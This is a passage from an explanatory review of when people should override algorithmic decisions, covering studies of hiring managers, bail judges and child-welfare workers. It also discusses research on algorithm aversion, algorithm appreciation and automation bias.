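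Grove and Meehl argue that many of an expert's disagreements with the algorithm come from weighing the same facts inconsistently, not from a deliberate decision to override it. A few sound overrides could be hidden among these disagreements, and an expert who gave up only the sound ones would become less accurate. Grove and Meehl advise experts to keep overriding but to set a high threshold. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested how well this worked.

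### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the threshold a number. Suppose a machine gets 90% of its pass/fail marks right. Before the marker reads an essay, the odds that its mark is wrong are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. She then notices something suspicious. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often she would notice it when the mark is wrong than when it is right. If *p* is the machine's accuracy,

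odds that the mark is wrong = (1 − *p*)/*p* × P(evidence if wrong)/P(evidence if right)

On a pass/fail scale, overriding raises expected accuracy only when these odds are better than even, which means that

P(evidence if wrong)/P(evidence if right) > *p*/(1 − *p*)

A machine that is 90% accurate is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so a person should overrule it only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right.

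A warning sign can seem convincing and still not justify overruling the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm marks 1,000 essays, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and a human marker checking them sees a warning sign in 60% of the wrongly marked essays and 10% of the correctly marked ones. The sign is six times as likely when the algorithm is wrong, but if she overrules it whenever she sees the sign, she corrects 60 marks and spoils 90. If she learns to recognise the sign more precisely, so that she still sees it in 60% of the wrongly marked essays but in only 5% of the correctly marked ones, she corrects 60 and spoils 45.

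This better sign is 12 times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right. The table shows the results of using it with machines of different accuracy. The numbers of marks are averages for 1,000 essays.

| Machine's accuracy | Evidence must be more than | Marks corrected | Marks spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 times likelier | 180 | 35 | +145 |
| 80% | 4 times likelier | 120 | 40 | +80 |
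| 90% | 9 times likelier | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 95% | 19 times likelier | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 |
| 99% | 99 times likelier | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 |

If an exam board replaced an 80% accurate marking machine with a 95% accurate one, a marker who had learned when to override the old machine would start to make the marking less accurate with her overrides, even though she was as skilled as before.

By the same rule, a person who merely disagrees with the machine should generally override it only if she is more accurate than it is. Suppose the marker is right 85% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the machine's. She disagrees with 85% of its wrong marks and 15% of its right ones, a ratio of about 5.7. This is below 9, so she should not override the machine just because she would have given a different mark. The reviewer in the earlier example, who overrode 30% of the wrong marks and 10% of the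 right ones, had a ratio of 3, so her overrides would have improved the results only if the machine had been less than 75% accurate.

The threshold also differs between kinds of essay. The earlier machine got 97% of short essays and 62% of long ones right. To overrule it on a short essay, a marker needs evidence that is more than 32 times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right, but on a long essay the evidence need only be more than 1.6 times as likely. The evidence must also be new, so the marker can't count bad spelling if the machine's judgment already reflects it.

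The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If leaving a wrong mark in place does three times as much harm as changing a right one, the threshold for overruling the 90% accurate machine falls from 9 to 3.

Professor X's hip cast is easily strong enough evidence to justify overruling the equation. The equation gives him a 16% chance of staying at home, so new evidence makes staying at home the more likely outcome only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. Hip casts are rare in both groups, but they must be far more than five times as common among those who stay in.

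### Hiring managers who overrule a test

People rarely know these ratios, but researchers can check whether overrides turn out well. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people they hired after testing began. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the firms paid for training that often lasted several weeks, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

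Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. To see whether managers improved on its ratings, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants and vacancies, because a manager with few green applicants has to hire some yellow ones. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

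Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had good additional information, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

To check whether the green applicants were unusually weak when managers passed them over, the researchers looked at applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer for reds. Greens and yellows who were initially passed over stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the reds hired first. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work. At the six firms with data on output per hour, the researchers found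 no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

The firms did not record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Some exceptions may have been sound, but they were too few or too small in their effects to make up for the rest. This is surprising because, among workers who had left, greens had stayed only 12 days longer than yellows on average, so a manager needed little evidence to justify preferring a yellow applicant.

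### Judges who depart from a bail score

Hiring managers may care about qualities that the researchers could not measure. Bail judges have a narrower task, at least in the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). The law there directs them to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) low. They receive a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

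A judge might override a recommendation because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with the scores about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate in that group with the expected rate among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. But the judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released.

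The researchers could get round this because the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. If a judge released every defendant below a certain score, the researchers could observe the misconduct rate for that whole group. If no judge did, they plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates among the people released, and extended the line to 100%. For example, if misconduct was 11% for judges who released 80% of a group and 12% for those who released 90%, the line would predict 13% if everyone went free. The researchers repeated this for different score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

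By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the standard error on that figure is 14 points. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, which implies a rate of about 9% among the people they detained. The 9% is rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points, but it suggests that the judges were not detaining the riskiest people.

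These results depend heavily on the random assignment. If the researchers had ignored it and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome beyond that point, the share was still at least 87%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, but they seem to have made better use of information that it lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached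 more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though such a case, however vivid, provides almost no information about the next defendant.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence about what the better judges do differently suggestive, because the study behind it had only 62 judges. A court would also find it hard to act on this evidence, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which of them should keep the power to override.

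Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it can share the blame if the defendant reoffends. A judge who has good evidence against a recommendation may therefore still follow it.

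### When the score itself is wrong

The hiring and bail studies tested people against algorithms that were working as intended, but a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a technical fault for a time. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording zeros where the records contained something else.

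De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, the agency provided services in more than half of those with scores that were too low and in 15% of the others. The workers therefore picked out many families whom investigators also considered in need of help.

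They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. This may partly reflect the need for a supervisor's approval, or the fact that missing a child in danger does more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

The workers may not have spotted the tool's errors, because they could have produced much the same pattern by reading the files and paying little attention to the score. They did pay it some attention, since they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label after the score was introduced, up from 58% before. But the study is better evidence that they kept reading the files than that they could recognise a bad score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could see the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.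 Workers who had always had a score might not do as well.

The corrected score is also an imperfect standard, since it is only a prediction. A more recent trial, with 4,681 observations, measured what happened to children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child-protection teams in a US county could consult a similar score, which the teams were free to ignore. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although those teams investigated the same share of cases overall as teams without it.

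The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but a team has to decide whether a visit would help. A family may have a high score because of its history, but if nothing has changed since the last visit, another visit may not help much. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score led them to talk more about family structure and recent changes. A team can therefore have a good reason to overrule an accurate score when the score predicts something other than what the team needs to know.

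The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it did not directly test whether teams were right to depart from the score. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone.

### Whether discretion is worth its cost

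The studies disagree partly because the people in them had different information. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that listed all of the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts. The child-protection workers also had a caller's account of what had just happened to a child, which a score based on past records could not include. But extra information is not enough, since the hiring managers could draw on interviews and still did worse when they overruled the test more often. People also have to know when their information is worth more than the algorithm's. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people tended to blend their own judgment with the algorithm's. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when their insight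 was less valuable.

The studies also measure different benefits. An average over thousands of ordinary cases includes the harm done by needless overrides, but it may contain few of the breakdowns in which a human check is most valuable. Suppose reviewers lower a machine's accuracy from 90% to 88% when it is working normally. When it has a fault, its accuracy falls to 50%, but the reviewers keep the final accuracy at 80%. They lose two points in normal cases and gain 30 in faulty ones, so letting them overrule the machine raises overall accuracy if faults affect more than one case in 16. Hardly anyone knows how common faults are, and in Allegheny County the people using the tool did not know it had a fault.

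The hiring and bail studies are good evidence that most people should override algorithms less often when they merely disagree with them. The case for overriding is stronger when the inputs are faulty, new facts have emerged, or the algorithm doesn't measure a relevant goal. People can look for these problems without overriding the algorithm every time they disagree, but only if they keep examining the case themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that Allegheny's workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. They also warn that workers might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

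## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The hiring managers and bail judges overruled algorithms more often than their results justified. Psychologists have studied for the past decade why people hesitate to use an algorithm that predicts better than they do, which they usually call *algorithm aversion*. Other experiments have found that people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm, the opposite effect, called *algorithm appreciation*.

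### What counts as aversion

Researchers have used "aversion" for several things that need different explanations. An essay marker may prefer a human colleague to a machine before she knows anything about either's accuracy. She may be willing to use the machine at first but drop it after a mistake she would have forgiven in a colleague. Or she may distrust the machine because it marks badly. The machine in the earlier example got only 62% of long essays right, so a marker who is right 85% of the time has good reason to ignore it on those essays.

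It can be reasonable even to lose more trust in the machine than in a person after the same mistake. Suppose the marker thinks a new machine is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time). A poor machine makes six times as many mistakes, so after one wrong mark the chance that she has a good machine falls from 50% to 14%. If she was 95% sure that her colleague was a good marker, the same mistake from him lowers that only to 76%. She loses much more trust in the machine, but only because she knew less about it beforehand. To show that people are biased against algorithms, an experiment has to let them see how both the algorithm and the person perform.

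### Betting on a model or on oneself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They read details about real former applicants, such as test scores, interview ratings and work experience. They then predicted each applicant's percentile rank among classmates on a measure of success that combined grades, classmates' respect, first employer and later career. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same details.

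The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 practice applicants and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend entirely on their own forecasts or entirely on the model's, at $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

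A later study used the same design online with 1,036 people, who predicted how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They practised on ten states and then bet on a single forecast, which paid $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. The model outperformed the participants by much more in this task, with an average error of 4.3 ranks against their 8.3. In the business-school task, the average errors were 22 percentiles for the model and 27 for the participants.

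Two re-analyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, report how many people in each group bet on the model.

| What participants saw first | Business-school task | Airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts and the results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
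| Both sets of forecasts and the results | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Most participants who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, so these participants had no general preference for human judgment. Seeing the model's errors made many participants less willing to bet on it, but seeing their own, larger errors did not make them less willing to bet on themselves.

Some of the drop was justified doubt, because a few participants beat the model in practice. Of the 90 people in the business-school study who saw both sets of forecasts, 29 had done at least as well as the model, and the published test statistics imply that only two of those 29 bet on it. The other 61 had seen the model do better, yet only 19 (31%) bet on it, compared with 64% of the people who had not seen its forecasts. The effect was smaller in the airline study, where the model had a bigger lead. Of the 230 people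 who saw the model do better, 103 (45%) bet on it, compared with 57% of those who had not seen its forecasts. A smaller run of the airline study, with 410 people, found no clear difference among those who had seen the model do better.

In the business-school study, watching the model err made people's estimates of its accuracy more realistic, though still far too high. People who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model came within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 37%. The real figure was about 18%, based on the model's average earnings of $1.78 out of a possible $10.

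The same people guessed that their own forecasts were that close 32% of the time, when the real figure for participants was about 14%. On average, they still rated the model slightly higher than themselves, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after placing their bets, but a wish to justify the bet would have raised their rating of themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar gap in all five studies. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance matters here because participants' choices changed more than their stated beliefs can explain.

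People's attachment to their own forecasts explains part of this. In another of the studies, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. Seeing the model err also made them less willing to bet on it, but more of them bet on it than in the first study, where the alternative was their own judgment. People also favoured themselves more when the task seemed easy. When the researchers paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, rather than within five, participants became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer of them bet on the model.

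### A little control over the forecast

If people reject an algorithm because they know it will sometimes be wrong, they might accept it if they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this by asking participants to predict how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers told participants in advance that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

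In the first experiment, 288 people made 20 forecasts for a bonus of up to $5. Some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, and only 32% of them chose the model. Of those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, as did 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the forecasts.

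| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so people who could adjust its forecasts by only two can hardly have chosen it because they expected to fix its mistakes. They seem to have wanted some say in the forecast, and not to have minded much how small it was. They also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to.

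The effect also lasted after people learned how inaccurate their forecasts had been. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, saw their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust them. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be.

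People want control over advice from other people as well as from algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 participants, the chance to adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm over their own judgment from 46% to 69%. The share who chose another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, a similar increase. When an experiment offers only an algorithm's forecasts, a dislike of being bound by someone else's forecasts may therefore look like a dislike of algorithms.

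In a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) found that being able to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on trust, while prior experience lowered trust. This need not contradict the earlier experiments, since people may use an algorithm they can adjust without trusting it more. In the third experiment, however, people who could adjust the model became more confident in it relative to their confidence in themselves.

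### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, suspected that earlier experiments had mixed up distrust of algorithms with people's attachment to their own opinions, so they kept the advice the same and changed only its label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm just averaged the guesses.

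The researchers then calculated the weight of advice, or how far each person had moved towards the advice. They repeated the comparison with forecasts of songs' positions in the charts and with predictions of how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another.

| Task | Participants | Weight if labelled as an algorithm's | Weight if labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
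| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, with advice from one other person | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave an algorithm's advice more weight than human advice even when they were guessing about romance. Another 52 people could choose whether to get advice on how heavy a man was from an algorithm or from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the romance experiment to 119 researchers, recruited largely through a society for the study of decision making, and asked them to predict the results. On average, the researchers predicted that human advice would get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got 0.11 less.

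The preference for algorithms weakened when people could rely on their own judgment instead. In an experiment with 403 people, which used the airline task from the 2015 studies, participants chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgment than when it was another participant's. The preference was also weaker among experts. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In the baseball experiment, the more knowledgeable people had also done worse.

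Even the participants who preferred the algorithm's advice relied on it less than they should have. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds. Someone who first guessed 183 and gave the advice a weight of 0.45 would end at 174, ten pounds too high. With a weight of 0.30, she would end at 177. If she had adopted the advice completely, she would have been wrong by only one pound.

### How both findings can hold

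The same person could show both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation without changing her mind, because the two experiments compare the algorithm with different alternatives and use different measures. Suppose she moves 45% of the way from her own guess to an algorithm's, but only 30% of the way to a stranger's. By Logg and colleagues' measure, she appreciates algorithms. But if she had to bet everything on either the algorithm's guess or her own, she would look averse, choosing her own because she gives the algorithm's less than half the weight.

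The studies also differ in what participants had seen. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. People in the first two rows of the 2015 results had not seen the model's forecasts either, and most of them bet on the model as well. The results are therefore consistent for people who have not seen an algorithm make errors.

In the supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, the researchers told participants that the forecasts on offer were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, whether they came from an algorithm or another person. When participants couldn't adjust the forecasts, 46% chose the algorithm's over their own, but only 21% chose the other person's. Most people preferred their own judgment in both cases, but their greater willingness to use the algorithm, despite the same stated error, is strong evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, at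 least in forecasting tasks like this one.

These comparisons give better support to the finding that people lose more trust in an algorithm than in a person after an error. This happened when the alternative to the algorithm was another person, and among people who had seen the model do better. Still, nearly all the evidence described so far comes from students and online workers doing a few forecasting tasks, and people might react differently to medical advice or driverless cars.

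### What hundreds of comparisons show

Two large meta-analyses cover this wider range. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that people favoured AI. The first, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. The average was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

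The next table separates the contexts, after the removal of eight outlying results.

| AI seen as more capable? | Tailoring seen as necessary? | Average *d* | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 46 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | 14 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | 53 |
| No | No | −0.47 | 35 |

The bottom two rows may not show aversion in the strict sense, because it is reasonable to prefer a human to a less capable machine. These averages don't show whether people judged the machine's capability correctly. The second row is more puzzling, since people preferred humans despite seeing AI as more capable, but it has the fewest samples.

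Results also vary a lot around these averages. Even in the most favourable contexts, 80% of new studies should find a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find a preference for humans. The explanation also depends on using capability and tailoring as the two dimensions. When the researchers replaced capability with how analytical a task was, or tailoring with how emotional it was, the classification no longer predicted where people would prefer AI.

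*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and focused on consumers. The average effect was −0.21, a mild preference for humans. Responses were most negative to robots and less negative to AI assistants or plain algorithms. They were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. The preference for humans was weaker in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial set-ups had exaggerated it.

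It also faded over time, especially when researchers asked about competence or performance, and was close to zero in the most recent years. The first meta-analysis included no studies published after 2022, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to recent AI systems. In some newer experiments, people relied more on chatbots than on human advisers. A change over time could reflect familiarity, better systems or a shift in what researchers choose to study, and yearly averages cannot separate these explanations.

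The variation again matters more than the average of −0.21. A single new result would likely fall between about −1.20, a strong preference for humans, and 0.78, a strong preference for AI, so the average is little help in predicting how essay markers will treat a marking machine.

### Why people turn away from algorithms

One old explanation is that people expect algorithms to be perfect. In the airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it actually got about six right. After seeing its forecasts, people lowered their guess to about 15. Disappointment that large could well damage trust.

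In every group, people thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast, so they did not choose humans in the hope of perfection. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, seeing it err lowered the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

Later work by Dietvorst and Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, offers a different version of this explanation. They suggest that people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, particularly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one forecaster is always off by 10 points, and another is exactly right a quarter of the time and off by 20 points otherwise. The second has a larger average error, 15 points, but is the only one who is ever exactly right. Someone who cares mainly about exact answers could sensibly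 choose the second, though this would count as a mistake in an experiment that scored average error.

People may also think that humans learn from their mistakes and algorithms do not. Participants in the 2015 studies rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but rated the model better at weighing information consistently. In the study where all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, participants improved little with practice. Their average error fell from 29.1 percentiles in the practice round to 28.6 in the paid round, while the model's stayed at 22.6.

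In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced algorithm aversion to the belief that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), 1,167 people did financial or healthcare tasks for money and used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label. This is good evidence that the belief affects behaviour. Whether the label helps people depends on whether the algorithm really improves.

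The evidence that people reject formulas because they feel too unique is less direct. Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better than the model at treating each student as an individual, but did not think so about US states. The meta-analysis of 163 studies also found that people favoured humans when a decision seemed to need tailoring. Both results fit the idea that people object to a formula when it judges a person. Neither shows that they object because they think their own case is special. Participants in the 2015 studies, for example, were forecasting for strangers.

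Professionals might avoid algorithms because they are accountable to others. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid an algorithm even if she trusts it. Researchers have also found aversion among professional auditors, who must be able to defend their work. But accountability can also make people more likely to follow an algorithm, as it may have done with Albright's bail judges. Accountability cannot explain the 2015 results, because those participants answered to nobody and had only their own bonus at stake.

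The wish for control has the clearest experimental support, because researchers varied how much control people had and measured what they chose. But this wish explains why people resist advice in general better than it explains why they judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's.

### Remedies and what they measure

*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies had a modest effect of 0.23. Changing the environment in which people interact with the algorithm worked better than remedies aimed at the person or the algorithm.

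A remedy of this kind is judged a success if people use the algorithm more. This makes sense in experiments where the algorithm is better on average and nobody can tell when it is wrong. The business-school and airline models both beat the participants, so anyone who always bet on the model would have done well without knowing anything about individual forecasts. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people likewise did better by following the near-perfect advice more. These designs can reveal under-reliance, but they can't show whether people would stop following an algorithm when it deserved less trust.

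The essay-marking machine illustrates the difference. It marked 97% of the 800 short essays and 62% of the 200 long ones correctly. Suppose a human marker working alone would get 85% of both kinds right.

| Whose marks count | Share of marks from the machine | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hers for every essay | 0% | 85% |
| The machine's for every essay | 100% | 90% |
| The machine's for short essays, hers for long ones | 80% | 94.6% |

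A remedy that persuaded her to accept every mark would raise accuracy by five points and count as a complete success if judged by uptake. But if she had already been using the machine only for short essays, the same remedy would raise uptake from 80% to 100% and lower accuracy by 4.6 points.

In the experiments on adjustable forecasts, people showed little sign of knowing which forecasts to change. In the first round of the third experiment, where the researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could adjust the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than people who had to accept them. In the second round, people who chose to adjust by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, and those who chose to leave the forecasts alone were off by 18.2, which is not a measurable difference. Free adjusters were off by 20.3, and people who relied on themselves by 24.5. Dietvorst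 and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but argue that this may be acceptable if people would otherwise not use the model at all. A tight limit on changes keeps the added error small, but it would also stop people from correcting a large error. The researchers accept that large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm does not.

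Participants in the 2015 studies saw the true result for every practice forecast, which few people outside a laboratory do. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm if they don't see its errors. If a machine marks essays with 90% accuracy, someone who checks five of its marks has a 59% chance of finding no errors. At 70% accuracy, the chance is still 17%. Whether that person becomes averse to the machine may therefore depend on which five essays they check.

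## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice, and what reduces it

A marker who checks five of the machine's marks and finds nothing wrong may check the next fifty less carefully. Aviation psychologists studied this problem in the 1990s, when pilots began to work with computers that monitored the instruments for them. They used the term *automation bias* for cases where a person relies on a machine instead of checking the evidence, and so follows its wrong output or misses a problem it failed to flag.

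### Two kinds of error

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Llewellyn van Zyl, 2026) gives the usual definitions of two errors. A person makes an error of *commission* when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of *omission* when she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her. A marker makes an error of commission if the marking machine fails a good essay and she confirms the fail with the essay open in front of her. If the machine also checks for plagiarism, she makes an error of omission when she passes a copied essay because no flag appeared. Williams used the same terms for mistakes in a legal tool's output, but here they describe what the person does.

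Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and instruments that were always right. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

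Engineers also speak of *complacency*, which means checking an automated process less often than one should, and so noticing a malfunction late or not at all. Automation bias means giving the machine's output too much weight when making a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Experts were susceptible as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

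A person can miss a machine's errors without being complacent. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers should call people complacent only when they monitor less than an ideal observer would with the same time and tasks. A marker who has time to re-mark only 50 essays will miss most of the machine's errors, however diligent she is. Calling her complacent would require showing that she should have checked more essays, or different ones.

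### Why people stop looking

A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check

The rarer a machine's errors are, the longer it takes to find each one by checking. Consider a marker who takes ten minutes to re-mark an essay and catches every error in the essays she re-marks. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, she spends an average of 100 minutes for each error she finds. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she spends 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

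Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as a baggage screener does. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If the same rates applied to a machine's mistakes, a person checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of 500 errors from a very poor machine and 3 of 10 from a very good one. Fewer errors would remain in the better machine's results, but the person would catch a smaller share of the errors it made.

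When workload is high, people have to take time from another task to check an automated system. In experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, people who only had to watch an automated system noticed nearly all of its failures. When they also had to do other tasks by hand, they missed many, especially if the system's reliability had stayed constant. Van Zyl likewise reports that automation bias is more common under time pressure.

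Some outputs are also hard to check even when there is time. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, report that people defer more to a machine as its output gets harder to confirm independently. When software outlines a suspicious patch on a scan, a doctor can inspect it in seconds. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. He suggests this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea directly.

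### Wrong suggestions on scans

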